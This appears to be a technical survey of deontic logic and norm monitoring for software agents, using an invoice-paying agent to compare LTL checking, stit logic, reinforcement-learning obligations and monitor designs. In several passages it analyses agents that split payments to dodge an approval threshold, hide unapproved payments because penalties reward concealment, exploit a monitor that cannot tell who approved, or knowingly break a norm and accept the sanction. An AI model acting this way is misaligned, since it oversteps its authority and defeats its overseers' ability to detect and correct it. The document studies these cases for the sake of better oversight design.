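In *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance*, Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2008) added such references to LTL in order to check the records of American blood banks. One rule requires a hepatitis B test for every donation, except as another rule specifies. Under that other rule, banks need not test donations of source plasma. A third requires hepatitis B tests to use a screening kit, and the researchers take it to apply only to tests that the first rule requires. One could combine all three into a single duty to test every donation other than source plasma with a screening kit, but the full first rule has six exceptions with their own qualifications, and a combined duty can be exponentially longer than the original rules.

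They label each rule as an obligation or a permission, and allow its condition to refer to other rules. Adapted to the invoice agent, with by(N3, pay) meaning "pay" holds according to N3, the norms become:

N1 (obligation): ¬approved ∧ ¬by(N3, pay) ⇝ ¬pay

N2 (obligation): pay ∧ by(N1, ¬pay) ⇝ F notify

N3 (permission): emergency ⇝ pay

N2 no longer has a deadline because the language includes "always" and "eventually" but not "next". At each step of a run, the checker finds the rules whose conditions are true and records what they require or permit, whether or not the agent complies. In R2 (pay, notify), it records ¬pay at step 0 because of N1. The agent pays anyway, so N2's condition is true. In R4 (emergency, pay), N3 prevents N1 from applying, so N2 does not apply either. The checker records whether N1 is in force separately from whether the agent obeys it. Governatori's formulas for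 the privacy act failed because they did not make this distinction. Amending N3 also leaves the text of N1 and N2 unchanged.

References make the logic much harder to compute with. Dinesh and colleagues report that rules with references can encode first-order logic, so no algorithm can decide in general whether every possible run satisfies them. A checker can still evaluate a finished log, but for each reference it must test whether one formula implies another. In the worst case, the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the regulation and a power of the number of donations.

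The blood bank rules are easier to check than the worst case. To determine whether a donation is exempt, the checker only has to test whether that donation is source plasma, without examining any others. A compiler can therefore replace each reference to another rule with a test of that rule's condition. Dinesh and colleagues tried this on 12 sentences of the regulation (seven obligations and five permissions). Compiling them took 26 seconds. Checking synthetic records took 12 seconds for 100 donations and about 17 minutes for 10,000, so the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of donations. They considered this practical for auditing short logs but too slow for monitoring a system as it runs. No algorithm can determine in general whether a set of rules is this easy to check, so the result may not carry over to a company's own policies.

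### What counts as a payment without approval?

A constitutive norm has the form "X counts as Y in context C". In the 2023 proceedings, Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich mention a department in which a secretary's signature counts as the employer's. For the invoice agent, suppose N1 covers only payments over €1,000, and the agent settles an invoice for €1,800 with two payments of €900. Neither payment needs approval unless the company adds a norm such as this:

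- N5: for the purposes of N1, payments on the same invoice count as one payment of their total amount.

No run can violate N5 itself, but N5 makes the second payment a violation of N1, and the agent must then give notice under N2. Without N5, the same payment would exploit a loophole without violating any norm.

To express N5 in a formula, an engineer could label any payment "large" if it takes the total for its invoice above €1,000. N1 then becomes G ¬(large ∧ ¬approved ∧ ¬emergency). The formula cannot add up the amounts, so another program has to set the label. The formula also leaves out the context, and the company's bank may still treat the transfers as two payments. A rule about bank fees would then need a different label. If someone disputes a violation, the formula does not show whether they disagree about the amounts or about the company's decision to combine them.

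Approval also depends on a constitutive norm. A click by the finance officer counts as approval, but the same click by an intern does not. The officer has the power to approve payments, which is different from having permission to approve them. Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich illustrate the difference with canon law, under which priests who leave the priesthood keep their sacramental powers but may no longer use them. Similarly, a company could forbid its finance officer to approve anything while on leave without making the officer's approvals invalid. An officer who approved a payment anyway would break a rule, but the agent could make the payment without violating N1. Computer systems generally treat permission and power as the same thing, so they cannot represent an approval that is forbidden but valid.

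### Conflicting duties

Priorities don't help if two managers of equal rank give the agent contradictory orders, one to pay an invoice today and the other not to. Axiom D rules out such a conflict, but von Wright had in mind a single rational legislator, who would never issue both orders.

As in Chisholm's example, dropping axiom D alone would make everything obligatory. One might also stop the logic from combining duties that contradict each other, but Olszewski and colleagues point out that this does not help either. If *p* stands for "the agent pays the invoice" and *q* for "the agent deletes the ledger", the derivation goes as follows:

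1. O*p* (the first order)
2. O¬*p* (the second order)
3. O(*p* ∨ *q*) (from 1, because *p* entails *p* ∨ *q*)
4. O((*p* ∨ *q*) ∧ ¬*p*) (from 2 and 3, which are consistent with each other)
5. O*q* (from 4)

Logicians responded to this result, known as van Fraassen's paradox, by designing systems in which a duty does not automatically extend to everything it entails. This blocks lines 3 and 5, so the agent has two conflicting duties but no duty to delete the ledger. The drawback, as in the gentle murder case, is that specific bans no longer follow from general ones.

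If one formula combines the two orders, every run violates it. A checker then reports a failure whatever the agent does, and the result does not show whether the agent or the orders are at fault. If each order has its own formula, every run violates exactly one of them, and a drafter who compares the results can see that the orders conflict.

### Rights, and who can demand a remedy

The operator O does not specify who owes a duty or to whom. The person owed the duty matters after a violation, because they can often waive it or demand compensation. In 1913, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld paired legal positions so that whenever one party holds a position, another holds its counterpart.

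| Position | Counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | The finance officer has a claim to be notified, and the agent has a duty to notify the officer. |
| Privilege | No-claim | In an emergency, the agent has the privilege of paying without approval, and the officer has no claim that it wait. |
| Power | Liability | The officer can approve a payment, which changes what the agent may do. |
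| Immunity | No-power | If the officer cannot withdraw approval after a payment, the agent is immune from such a change. |

*Contrary-to-Duty Rights* (Dong, van der Torre and Yu, 2025) applies this scheme to what happens when someone fails to fulfil a duty. In one example, a tenant has not paid the rent by the due date. Under one kind of lease, the landlord has an immediate claim to a late fee. Under another, the landlord has only a power to recognise the breach, and the tenant owes no fee until the landlord uses it. A valid excuse gives the tenant an immunity, so the landlord can no longer recognise a breach. The parties can also agree on a later date, which changes the original duty, so the landlord cannot penalise the tenant for missing the first date.

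N2 gives the finance officer a claim that arises at once. A norm based on a power would be:

- N6: if the agent has violated N1, the finance officer may demand a written explanation, which the agent must then give within three steps.

A formula can express either kind of remedy if the log includes the officer's demands. For N2, the formula is G(*v* → *n*₃), as before. For N6, it is G(demand → *e*₃), where "demand" stands for a valid demand and *e*₃ for an explanation within three steps. R3, in which the agent pays without giving notice, violates the first formula but not the second, because nobody demands anything. However, the second formula leaves out the conditions that make a demand valid, which are most of the norm. Another program has to check that the demand came from the officer, that the agent has no immunity, and that the two sides have not already agreed to treat the payment as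 approved.

Dong and colleagues go further and say that when a remedy depends on a power, no violation is recognised until someone uses that power. This suits a contract between parties who can look after their own interests, but it works less well for an AI agent, because an agent that hides a payment also prevents anyone from recognising the breach. N6 is reasonable for explanations, but the duty to notify has to arise automatically, since the notice may be how the officer finds out about the payment.

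They also prevent two people from holding incompatible claims against the same party in the same circumstances. But debtors do create such claims, for instance by promising the same machine to two buyers, so this principle excludes some genuine conflicts, much as axiom D does.

The proposal by Dong and colleagues includes software agents that represent the parties and choose whether to recognise a breach, wait or revise the agreement. Language models may help find the reasons for each option, but the weights of those reasons come from policy, precedent and evidence. In the worked example, a city pays a contractor late, and the weights favour giving the city more time over demanding compensation. These weights are illustrative, and they leave the formal semantics to future work, so it is too early to say how well such agents would choose.

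## How is an obligation tied to one agent's choices?

Hohfeld's scheme identifies the parties to a duty, but this does not help if the agent with the duty cannot bring about what it requires. In a company that needs to pay its suppliers, "It ought to be that the invoice is approved" may be true. But if only the finance officer can approve the invoice, it does not follow that the invoice agent ought to see to it that the invoice is approved. Both statements have the same form in standard deontic logic. Stit logic, short for "seeing to it that", distinguishes them by describing what each agent's choice guarantees. Van Berkel and Lyon (2021), in *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, treat "agent *i* ought to see to it that" as the stronger, agentive reading of obligation.

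### What a choice guarantees

Stit logic models time as a tree whose nodes are moments. A history is one complete branch, much like a run except that the tree also contains the histories that could have happened instead. At each moment, an agent's choices divide the histories passing through that moment into groups that do not overlap. The agent's choice narrows the future to one group, and other agents and chance determine which history in that group happens. Agents who choose at the same moment are independent, meaning every combination of their choices is possible.

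The central operator has this truth condition:

[*a* stit: *p*] is true at a moment on a history if *p* is true on every history in the group that *a* chooses there.

Suppose the invoice agent can pay now or wait, while the officer approves or refuses. If the agent waits, it sees to it that there is no payment now, since no history in which it waits contains one. The agent cannot guarantee approval, because the officer can refuse whether it pays or waits. An LTL formula could not express this difference, since its truth depends on a single run, and a guarantee also depends on the other possible runs.

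Every choice trivially guarantees what is already settled, such as yesterday's payments. *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (van Berkel, 2023) describes a "deliberative" version of the operator that also requires that *p* could still have been false.

### Dominance

The philosopher John Horty built a theory of obligation on these trees in his 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic*. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, summarises it for engineers. Each history has a number for its value, which all the agents share. One choice weakly dominates another if, whatever the other agents do, every history it allows is at least as good as every history the other choice allows. It strictly dominates if the reverse is not also true. When an agent has finitely many choices, Horty's rule is:

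O[*a* stit: *p*] is true at a moment if every choice of *a* that no other choice strictly dominates guarantees *p*.

With some invented values, the rule gives the agent and the officer different duties.

| | Officer approves | Officer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent waits | 10 | 4 |
| Agent pays now | 6 | 0 |

Waiting is better than paying whether the officer approves (10 against 6) or refuses (4 against 0), so it is the only undominated choice, and the agent ought to see to it that it does not pay now. By the same reasoning, the officer ought to see to it that the invoice is approved. The best history contains an approval, so under standard deontic logic there ought to be one, but the agent has no duty to see to it. A company that wants its agent to do something about approvals has to require something the agent can guarantee, such as sending a request.

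The rule does not remove every old paradox. The odd duty to notify the officer or delete the ledger, for example, survives.

Horty's conditional obligation handles duties that follow a violation by comparing only the histories in which the condition holds, much as the preference logics compare only some worlds. Shea-Blymyer applies it to the cottage that must have no fence or else a white one, assigning values of 9 to no fence, 8 to a white fence and 7 to any other fence. The owner ought to see to it that there is no fence and, given a fence, that it is white. But if it is already settled that there will be a fence, every choice guarantees one, so the theory makes the fence obligatory, which contradicts the ban. To avoid this, the original duty must lapse once nobody can fulfil it, as in the logics that attach dates to obligations.

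Histories also need more than two possible values. Suppose we leave the officer out of the model, and that an agent that waits must then file the invoice, while an agent that pays without approval must then notify the officer. Values of 4 (wait, file), 3 (wait, don't file), 2 (pay, notify) and 1 (pay, don't notify) produce both of these duties and the duty to wait. With only the values 1 and 0, each of the two later duties requires a history worth 1 and a history worth 0, so waiting can lead to either value, and so can paying. Neither choice then dominates the other, and the duty to wait disappears. Van Berkel proves that two-valued scores for whole histories cannot support this kind of reasoning in general.

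### The miners

Dominance often doesn't determine what an agent ought to do when the agent lacks information. In the Miners' Puzzle, ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. They have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the right one saves everybody, blocking the wrong one drowns everybody, and blocking neither drowns one miner.

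| | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the miners are in shaft A, a rule that uses the facts requires the rescuers to block A, but they have no way of knowing the miners are there. Suppose we instead treat the miners' location like another agent's choice. Blocking A is better than blocking neither if the miners are in A and worse if they are in B. Each other pair of options also has a different winner depending on the location. All three options are therefore undominated, and together they guarantee only what was already settled. Most people think the rescuers should block neither shaft, which also has the best average outcome.

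Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, turns this calculation into a logic, the Deontic Action Model Logic. The logic assigns each possible world a number for how desirable it is. For each action, it keeps the worlds that fit the action's outcome. For example, blocking A keeps the world where the miners are in A and ten survive, and the world where they are in B and none do. It then averages the numbers over the worlds the agent cannot tell apart. An agent ought to perform an action under a condition if the condition holds after the action and no available alternative has a higher average. Cignarale proves that the logic's axioms are sound and complete.

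The averages assume that all the worlds are equally likely, and Cignarale leaves other probabilities to future work. If the probability that the miners are in A is *p*, blocking A saves 10*p* of them on average, which is more than 9 when *p* exceeds 0.9. A rescuer who hears tapping from shaft A may therefore have a different duty.

Expected value does not always determine which option an agent ought to choose. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) discusses Horty's bet on a hidden coin, in which a correct guess pays €10, a wrong guess pays nothing, and not betting pays €5. If heads and tails are equally likely, betting on heads, betting on tails and not betting all have an expected value of €5. If not betting also pays €10, dominance is enough to show that the agent ought not to bet, because not betting is never worse than guessing and sometimes better.

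Cignarale also applies the logic to a duty to inform. Alice must choose a drug for a patient. One drug nearly always works but is useless for patients with a certain allergy, and the other works 40% of the time. Alice does not know that the patient has the allergy, so the first drug has an average value of 50 given what she knows, and she ought to give it. Her colleague Bethany knows about the allergy. It follows in the logic that Bethany ought to tell Alice, provided that Alice, once she knows, ought to give the second drug.

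This result depends mostly on the condition. Before Alice chooses, Bethany considers two outcomes possible, worth 0 and 40, whether she speaks or not. Both of her options therefore average 20, and the logic makes tied options equally obligatory. Without the condition, then, she ought to speak and also ought to stay silent. A duty to notify would be better supported if the calculation included what Alice is likely to do with the information.

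### Checking the obligations of a learning agent

Expected value connects these logics to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. A policy specifies which action to take in each state.

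Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, unroll a Markov decision process into a stit tree. Each visit to a state becomes a moment, each action a choice, and each possible execution a history whose value is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The best choices in the tree are exactly the actions that maximise expected reward in the process. In their logic, an agent has a strategic obligation to ensure *p* if every optimal policy ensures *p*. The obligation can include a probability, such as "with probability at least 0.75, the agent never enters the playground".

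Their program checks an obligation in three steps:

1. Compute an optimal policy.
2. Delete every action that the policy does not choose.
3. Use an existing model checker for probabilistic systems, Storm, to test whether what remains satisfies the content of the obligation.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried this on a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and more than 3 million transitions. For the formulas with reported times, checking an obligation took 21 to 25 seconds on an ordinary processor. This is encouraging because, as Shea-Blymyer reports, some stit logics with several agents are undecidable. The program avoids that problem by checking one given process, which treats other agents' actions as chance. When several policies are optimal, the program picks one, so it can confirm an obligation that another optimal policy would not fulfil. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say the program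 could be changed to check every optimal policy.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas check a contrary-to-duty obligation by forcing the violation and testing what the agent ought to do in the states that follow. In their example, a delivery drone in high wind moves in the chosen direction 70% of the time and otherwise slips in another. When a checkpoint carries a high reward, the drone ought to ensure that it gets there next with probability at least 0.7. To force a violation, they moved the drone north, as if the wind had blown it off course. They then checked that from there it ought to return to its starting point, with probability at least 0.6, and try again.

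The method is sensible, but the example is not quite a violation. A drone that chooses the right direction has fulfilled its duty by ensuring a 0.7 probability of success, even if it then slips by chance. A test with an invoice agent would be cleaner. It would force an unapproved payment, then check whether every optimal policy from that state sends a notice within three steps.

### Changing a policy that falls short

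An agent that fails the check needs a different policy. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas gave the drone a reward of 10 at a hospital and a penalty of 1 everywhere else, and required it to avoid a playground with probability at least 0.75. The policy with the highest reward almost never avoided the playground. They adjusted this policy in small steps, raising the probability of compliance whenever it was below 0.75 and raising the expected reward otherwise. The expected reward fell from 142 to almost 120, and the probability of compliance eventually oscillated around 0.75. When they instead averaged the two adjustments at every step, the probability of compliance rose close to 1, but the expected reward fell to just under 110.

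The first method hovers around the threshold, so a designer has to check the final policy before using it. In 24 random grids where the agent had to discover the rewards as it went, average compliance rose but levelled off below the required probability.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start from a policy that already satisfies the constraint. They go through the states one at a time, discard any action that would make the probability of compliance too low, and switch to the best remaining action if it increases the expected reward. They prove that this procedure stops at a compliant policy that cannot be improved by any permitted change in a single state, because every switch preserves compliance and increases the expected reward, and there are only finitely many policies.

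Such a policy can still be far from the best one. Makarova and Abbas tested the method on processes with four and six states, small enough that they could find the best policy by trying every one. In the smaller process, the method found the best policy for both constraints they tried. In the larger one, with a constraint on reaching a target, it stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03 when 78.71 was possible. Choosing some permitted actions at random helped it move on from such policies to better ones. Under a harder constraint, to reach a goal without first entering a hazard, the method found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs at its best setting. They reported no tests on processes of realistic size.

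### Does a reward create a duty?

If an agent's duties are whatever maximises its reward, a badly chosen reward produces bad duties. Suppose the invoice agent loses 5 points whenever the officer learns of an unapproved payment, and the officer discovers 20% of the payments that the agent does not report. After such a payment, the agent loses 5 points if it notifies the officer and an average of 1 point if it stays silent. The agent therefore "ought" to see to it that the officer is not notified, which is the opposite of N2.

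The drone has a similar problem. Its best policy for the hospital reward does not avoid the playground, so under the logic's definition it has no obligation to avoid it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas took that requirement from the designers, not from the rewards.

Makarova and Abbas separate two rewards. An explicit reward encodes the agent's mission, such as reaching the hospital, and an implicit "deontic" reward encodes its duty. Among the policies that maximise the deontic reward, the agent looks for the one that best serves its mission, so a high mission reward creates no duty. But nobody writes the deontic reward down, and a suitable one may not exist. Makarova and Abbas cite proofs that step-by-step rewards cannot capture some LTL requirements, and they suspect the same is true of their probabilistic formulas. If so, someone would have to score whole histories instead, and the criterion for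 scoring them would have to be a logical statement of what the agent ought to do. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge this circularity and say that it seems to make the deontic reward unnecessary, contrary to the premise that obligations derive from utilities.

The objection therefore succeeds against treating reward as the source of duties. Deriving "obligations" from rewards is still useful as a test of incentives, and in the invoice example it would show the company that its penalties encourage concealment. The stit account of choice also survives the objection. Van Berkel gives a version that marks certain outcomes as ideal for each agent without assigning values, and proves that it validates the same formulas as models that assign values to moments. The ideal outcomes then have to come from norms that someone has laid down, as when designers give a learner explicit rules.

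### Actions that create duties

Agents also create obligations for themselves by acting. Someone who promises to help on Friday, for example, creates a duty to do so. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026) model such actions in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, using a door as an example. An agent that unlocks the door acquires a duty to have it locked again. Locking it ends that duty and creates another, to notify the manager.

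The situation calculus is a logical language in which a situation is the sequence of actions performed so far. For each fact that can change, one axiom specifies which actions make it true or false, and all other actions leave it unchanged. Kalala and colleagues treat obligation as another such fact. As in standard deontic logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every acceptable situation. Actions change which situations are acceptable. They state a theorem that the relevant action creates the duty, the duty persists through unrelated actions, and it ends when an action makes its content true. This lets a program work out an agent's current duties from its history of actions, without a separate rule for every action that leaves a duty unchanged.

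The stopping rule is too strong, however. Under the axiom, once an agent fulfils a duty, the only acceptable situations are those in which the content of the duty is false. By the definition of obligation, an agent that has just notified the manager then ought not to have notified the manager. The duty would end even if the acceptable situations included some with a notice and some without.

The account also cannot yet represent violations of duties. The duty to give notice after locking a door follows a proper act, whereas N2 applies only if a payment violates N1. Kalala and colleagues plan to add explicit markers for violations and the duties they trigger. Until then, an agent that never locks the door still has a duty to lock it, but the theory does not record that the agent is late.

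## How do multi-agent systems monitor norms and respond to violations?

To record that an agent has missed a deadline, a system needs a log, a clock and a program that compares them with the norms. In a normative multi-agent system, this program usually runs outside the agents because the operator may not know how an agent works internally or whether it will obey. The program lists the duties in force, checks new events against them, and responds if an agent breaks one.

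### The life cycle of a norm instance

*Reasoning about Normative Update* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2013) specifies a norm by its condition, content, deadline and sanction. Two of the invoice agent's norms fit this format, where *v* again means an unapproved payment outside an emergency.

| Norm | Condition | Content | Deadline | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | the invoice has no approval | do not pay it outside an emergency | approval | *s*₁ |
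| N2 | *v* | notify the finance officer | third step after the payment | *s*₂ |

These norms are general. When a norm's condition becomes true, it creates an instance, which is a duty about one particular payment. In R3 (pay, no notice), the instance of N2 goes through five stages:

1. At step 0 the agent makes an unapproved payment. This triggers N2, and an instance comes into force.
2. The instance stays in force at the following steps, although the payment is over and *v* is no longer true.
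3. At each step the monitor checks whether the agent has sent a notice and whether the deadline has arrived.
4. A notice at step 1, 2 or 3 would fulfil the instance. In R3 there is none by step 3, so the agent has violated it.
5. The system applies *s*₂, perhaps by suspending the agent's access to the bank account, and the instance ends.

N1 is a prohibition, so the payment in R3 violates it at once and incurs *s*₁.

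Because an instance ends once the agent has violated it, a notice at step 5 is no longer due. A company that still wants one has to write another norm. In this format, that norm cannot have "the agent has violated N2" as its condition, because conditions may mention only physical facts, not sanctions. For the same reason, N2 is triggered by *v*, a description of the act and its circumstances. Other languages are more flexible. In NPL, described in a survey in the Journal of Applied Logics, a sanction is an obligation on some agent to punish the violator, and if that agent does nothing, it also commits a violation.

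The distinction between norms and instances also matters when the norms change. If the company extends N2's limit to five steps while an instance is at step 2, someone has to decide whether the old deadline still applies. The Dagstuhl volume *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) describes programming rules for changing either the general norm or its instances. It also mentions two legal ways to cancel a norm, abrogation and annulment. Abrogation leaves the norm's past effects in place. Annulment removes them too, which is often difficult or impossible to program.

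### Preventing violations or responding to them

A system can regiment a norm by making violations impossible, or enforce it by responding to violations after they occur. The company could regiment N1 by having the bank reject any payment without an approval code.

A program that stands between an agent and its environment can regiment a norm by blocking or changing what the agent does. The Journal of Applied Logics survey describes truncation automata, which halt a system when it attempts a forbidden operation, and edit automata, which can also suppress the operation or insert others. Halting the invoice agent would hold up all its other invoices. If the program suppressed the payment without notifying the agent, the agent might record an invoice as settled when it was not. Inserting a request for approval is probably the most useful response.

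Prohibitions are easier to regiment than obligations because a filter can block a forbidden payment but cannot make an agent write a required notice. It can only block the agent's other actions until the agent writes the notice, or send a notice itself, which makes the agent's duty unnecessary.

Regimentation suits a norm if a violation would be hard to undo and the system can recognise it beforehand. N1 meets both conditions, but a filter without access to emergency declarations would block payments that N3 permits. Unforeseen exceptions are a bigger problem. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the example of a robot guide dog whose owner orders it forward at a green light as a car runs a red light. A dog that could not disobey would lead its owner into the car's path. They argue that designers can list every desirable and undesirable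 situation only in small, controlled environments, and that replacing norms with constraints in digital services can infringe people's basic rights.

Enforcement keeps this flexibility but depends on detecting violations. If an agent gains €100 by paying early without approval, and the company detects one such payment in four, the fine must exceed €400 to make the payment unprofitable on average. This assumes that the agent knows the detection rate, which it may have to estimate.

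If the company regiments N1 perfectly, N2 never applies, as with the formula for full compliance. N2 is still worth keeping in case the filter fails.

### Agents that weigh norms

Sanctions influence only agents that take them into account. BOID, an early architecture named after beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, represents all four as defeasible rules and applies them in a fixed order to derive a consistent set of goals. The Journal of Applied Logics survey gives the example of an agent that intends to go to a conference. It ought to book a cheap room and ought to book one near the venue, but it believes no room is both. Whichever obligation comes first in the order becomes a goal, and the agent violates the other. The order also settles conflicts between obligations and desires. An invoice agent that wants an early-payment discount will wait for approval if its obligations come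 before its desires, and will pay without approval if they come after.

Agents written in the language N-2APL consider how large a sanction is and how soon a deadline falls, which a fixed order does not take into account. According to the Dagstuhl volume, such an agent commits to plans that achieve its most important goals and obligations on time while respecting its most important prohibitions. It will violate a norm and accept the sanction if that serves its overall interests. This is reasonable for a parking fine but less so for N1, since an agent that values paying an urgent invoice more than avoiding *s*₁ will knowingly pay without approval. A company that wants no exceptions should either regiment the norm or rank it above every goal.

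An agent that enters an open system may also encounter norms that its designers never saw. The system can give it these norms as explicit rules, such as LTL formulas, and the agent can then try to adapt. Under a modest standard, the agent may stop running when it would otherwise violate a norm. This is enough for N1 but not for N2, because a stopped agent sends no notices. A stricter standard applies to the whole infinite run, and some agents cannot meet it for some sets of norms. For example, an agent that cannot send messages cannot fulfil N2 after an unapproved payment.

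### Institutions, roles and commitments

An electronic institution is a set of software rules for how agents interact. Agents enter it by taking on roles, and the institution divides their interaction into scenes that determine what each role may do and when. In an approval scene, for example, an agent in the payer role could send a request, and one in the officer role could approve or refuse it. The payer could move on to a payment scene only after an approval. ISLANDER is a language for writing such institutions, and AMELI is the platform that runs them. AMELI's norms concern only communication between agents, and it regiments all of them, meaning that it prevents agents from violating them.

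The modelling language MOISE+ describes an organisation by its roles and groups, its goals, and the norms that connect them, such as a duty of the payer role to settle invoices. Because the duty belongs to the role, the organisation can replace the agent without rewriting the norm. The platform JaCaMo combines this model with Jason, a language for programming agents, and CArtAgO, which provides their shared environment. Components called organisational artefacts manage the norms. However, the Dagstuhl volume pointed out in 2013 that Jason agents had no explicit mechanism for reasoning about norms, deadlines and sanctions as they ran, so the programmer had to work out how an agent would weigh a duty imposed by the organisation.

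A commitment is a duty that one agent, the debtor, owes to another, the creditor, usually under some condition. It corresponds to a claim in Hohfeld's scheme. As a commitment, N2 would be a promise by the invoice agent to notify the finance officer if it makes an unapproved payment, and the officer could release the agent from that promise. Slavkovik and colleagues mention Custard, a language by Amit Chopra and Munindar Singh that uses stored events to determine whether a norm is inactive, in force, satisfied or violated. Two companies with the same records could then agree on which duties were outstanding.

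### Predicting the effect of new norms

Before adopting norms, a company may want to know what its agent could still do under them, and at what cost. *Reasoning about Normative Update* answers this with a transition system, which is a graph of the possible states and the steps between them. A normative update is constructed as follows:

1. Unfold the graph into a tree that contains every possible run.
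2. Wherever a run violates a norm, add that norm's sanction to the state.
3. Delete every run that violates a regimented norm.

The first step is necessary because a state alone is not enough to determine whether a norm has been violated. For example, the absence of a notice by step 3 violates N2 only if the agent made an unapproved payment earlier.

Alechina and colleagues then extend temporal logic with limits on sanctions. In their logic, E≤*Z* F*p* means that on some run *p* eventually becomes true and the sanctions are no more than *Z*. *Z* is a multiset, a collection in which repetitions count. Two properties that the company might check are:

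- E≤0 F paid: the agent can get an invoice paid without any sanction.
- ¬E≤{*s*₁} F unreported: the agent cannot leave an unapproved payment unreported past the deadline and incur at most *s*₁.

Comparing these multisets ranks R1 to R4 in the same order as separate penalties for violating N1 and N2, but needs no numbers. It also leaves some runs unranked. For example, a run with two reported payments incurs {*s*₁, *s*₁} and R3 incurs {*s*₁, *s*₂}. Neither multiset contains the other, so the company would have to decide for itself which run is worse.

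Checking such formulas for one agent is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A second logic covers groups of agents and can express, for instance, that a group has a strategy for reaching a goal with at most one sanction, whatever the other agents do. Both logics assume that every violation incurs its sanction, so they overestimate the sanctions an agent would incur when a real monitor misses some violations.

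### How many agents have to comply?

A norm may achieve its purpose even if some agents ignore it. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (2009), represent a set of norms as a list of forbidden transitions, each belonging to the agent that would cause it. If an agent complies, its forbidden transitions disappear from the system. They then define three measures for a given objective:

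- A group is sufficient if the objective is met whenever all its members comply, whatever anyone else does.
- A group is necessary if the objective is met only when all its members comply.
- The resilience of the norms is the largest number *k* such that the objective is met even if any *k* agents ignore them.

In their example, four people (*a* to *d* in the original) share one printer, two scanners and three computers. Ann needs the printer and a computer, Bob the printer and a scanner, Cas a scanner and a computer, and Dee only a scanner. The norm is that anyone who holds everything they need must release it at their next turn, and the objective is that everyone repeatedly gets what they need. Ann and Bob are both necessary because either could keep the only printer. Together they are not sufficient, because Cas and Dee could keep both scanners and leave Bob without one. Adding either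 Cas or Dee makes them sufficient. The resilience is 0, because the objective fails if Ann alone ignores the norm. If Ann leaves, any two of the remaining three are sufficient, and the resilience rises to 1.

These definitions help a company decide which invoice norms to regiment. If the objective is that no unapproved payment ever occurs, every agent with access to the account is necessary, so the resilience is 0 and the company should prefer regimentation. If the objective is that any unapproved payment gets reported, and three agents can see the ledger and are each required to report, one compliant agent is enough and the resilience is 2.

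An objective can fail because more agents comply with their norms. Suppose a company wants it to remain possible to pay an urgent invoice, but forbids its finance officer to approve anything while on leave. If only the invoice agent complies, the officer can still approve the payment, but if both comply, nobody can pay the invoice until the officer returns. Testing whether a group's compliance is sufficient for an objective therefore requires considering larger groups too, and Ågotnes and colleagues prove that the general problem is co-NP-complete. The problem is easy for objectives that must hold on every run, such as the absence of unapproved payments, because extra compliance can only remove runs.

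### What a monitor can observe

*Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) describes a monitor by the yes-or-no questions it can answer about each state. The monitor cannot distinguish two runs that produce the same answers at every step, so if only one of them violates a norm, the monitor's verdict on both is "undefined".

In one example, a car must travel at 60 mph but might travel at 60, 70 or 80. A camera that detects only speeds above 70 will catch a car at 80. But it cannot distinguish 60 from 70, so it can never confirm that a car has complied.

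An invoice monitor has a similar problem if it records that someone clicked "approve" but not who. An intern's click, which is not an approval, then looks the same as the officer's, and only a payment with no click is a certain violation. The company could record who clicked, or it could replace N1 with a norm that the monitor can check, such as "do not pay before someone has clicked". Alechina and colleagues give an algorithm that generates replacements of this kind that miss as few violations of the original norm as possible. However, an agent that learns that the company enforces only the replacement can pay on an intern's click without fear of a sanction.

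Even a monitor that can observe everything has to wait for some verdicts. The Journal of Applied Logics survey describes a method with three verdicts for unfinished runs. The verdict is "satisfied" if every continuation of the run satisfies the norm, "violated" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. After R1 (approve, pay), the verdict on G ¬*v* is inconclusive while the agent is still working, because the agent might later make an unapproved payment. Compliance with a permanent ban can be certified only after the agent has stopped for good.

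Some violations do not show up in a log of events:

- A missing notice violates N2 only if the log covers every channel through which a notice could have come.
- A log can show that the agent sent a notice, but not that the notice was true. Similarly, a university can automatically check that feedback to a student contains a grade and enough text, but hardly whether it is proper feedback.
- Some duties depend on what someone knew. A record of a provider's actions, for example, may not reveal whether it had the grounds for suspicion that trigger Article 20 of the EU AI Act.
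- What an agent guaranteed, in the sense of stit logic, depends on runs that never happened.

A monitor can sometimes infer an event that it did not observe. If an account's balance has fallen and only one agent has access to it, that agent has probably made a payment. More sensors would also help, but they cost money. In *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems*, Criado criticises the common assumption that monitoring is free or that monitors have unlimited resources, and proposes a monitor that selects which resources to deploy.

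### Four kinds of disobedience

A monitor can also infer little from events about why an agent broke a norm. Slavkovik and colleagues define disobedience as an intentional violation and argue that the right response depends on the agent's reasons. They distinguish four types of disobedience.

| Type | Typical behaviour | Institution's response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | The agent hides the act and has no justification. | Apply the sanction and audit the monitoring. |
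| Justified exception | The agent gives a justification and expects no sanction. | Record the violation and waive or reduce the sanction. |
| Civil disobedience | The agent acts openly, argues that the norm should change and accepts the sanction. | Apply the sanction and record the protest for a review of the norm. |
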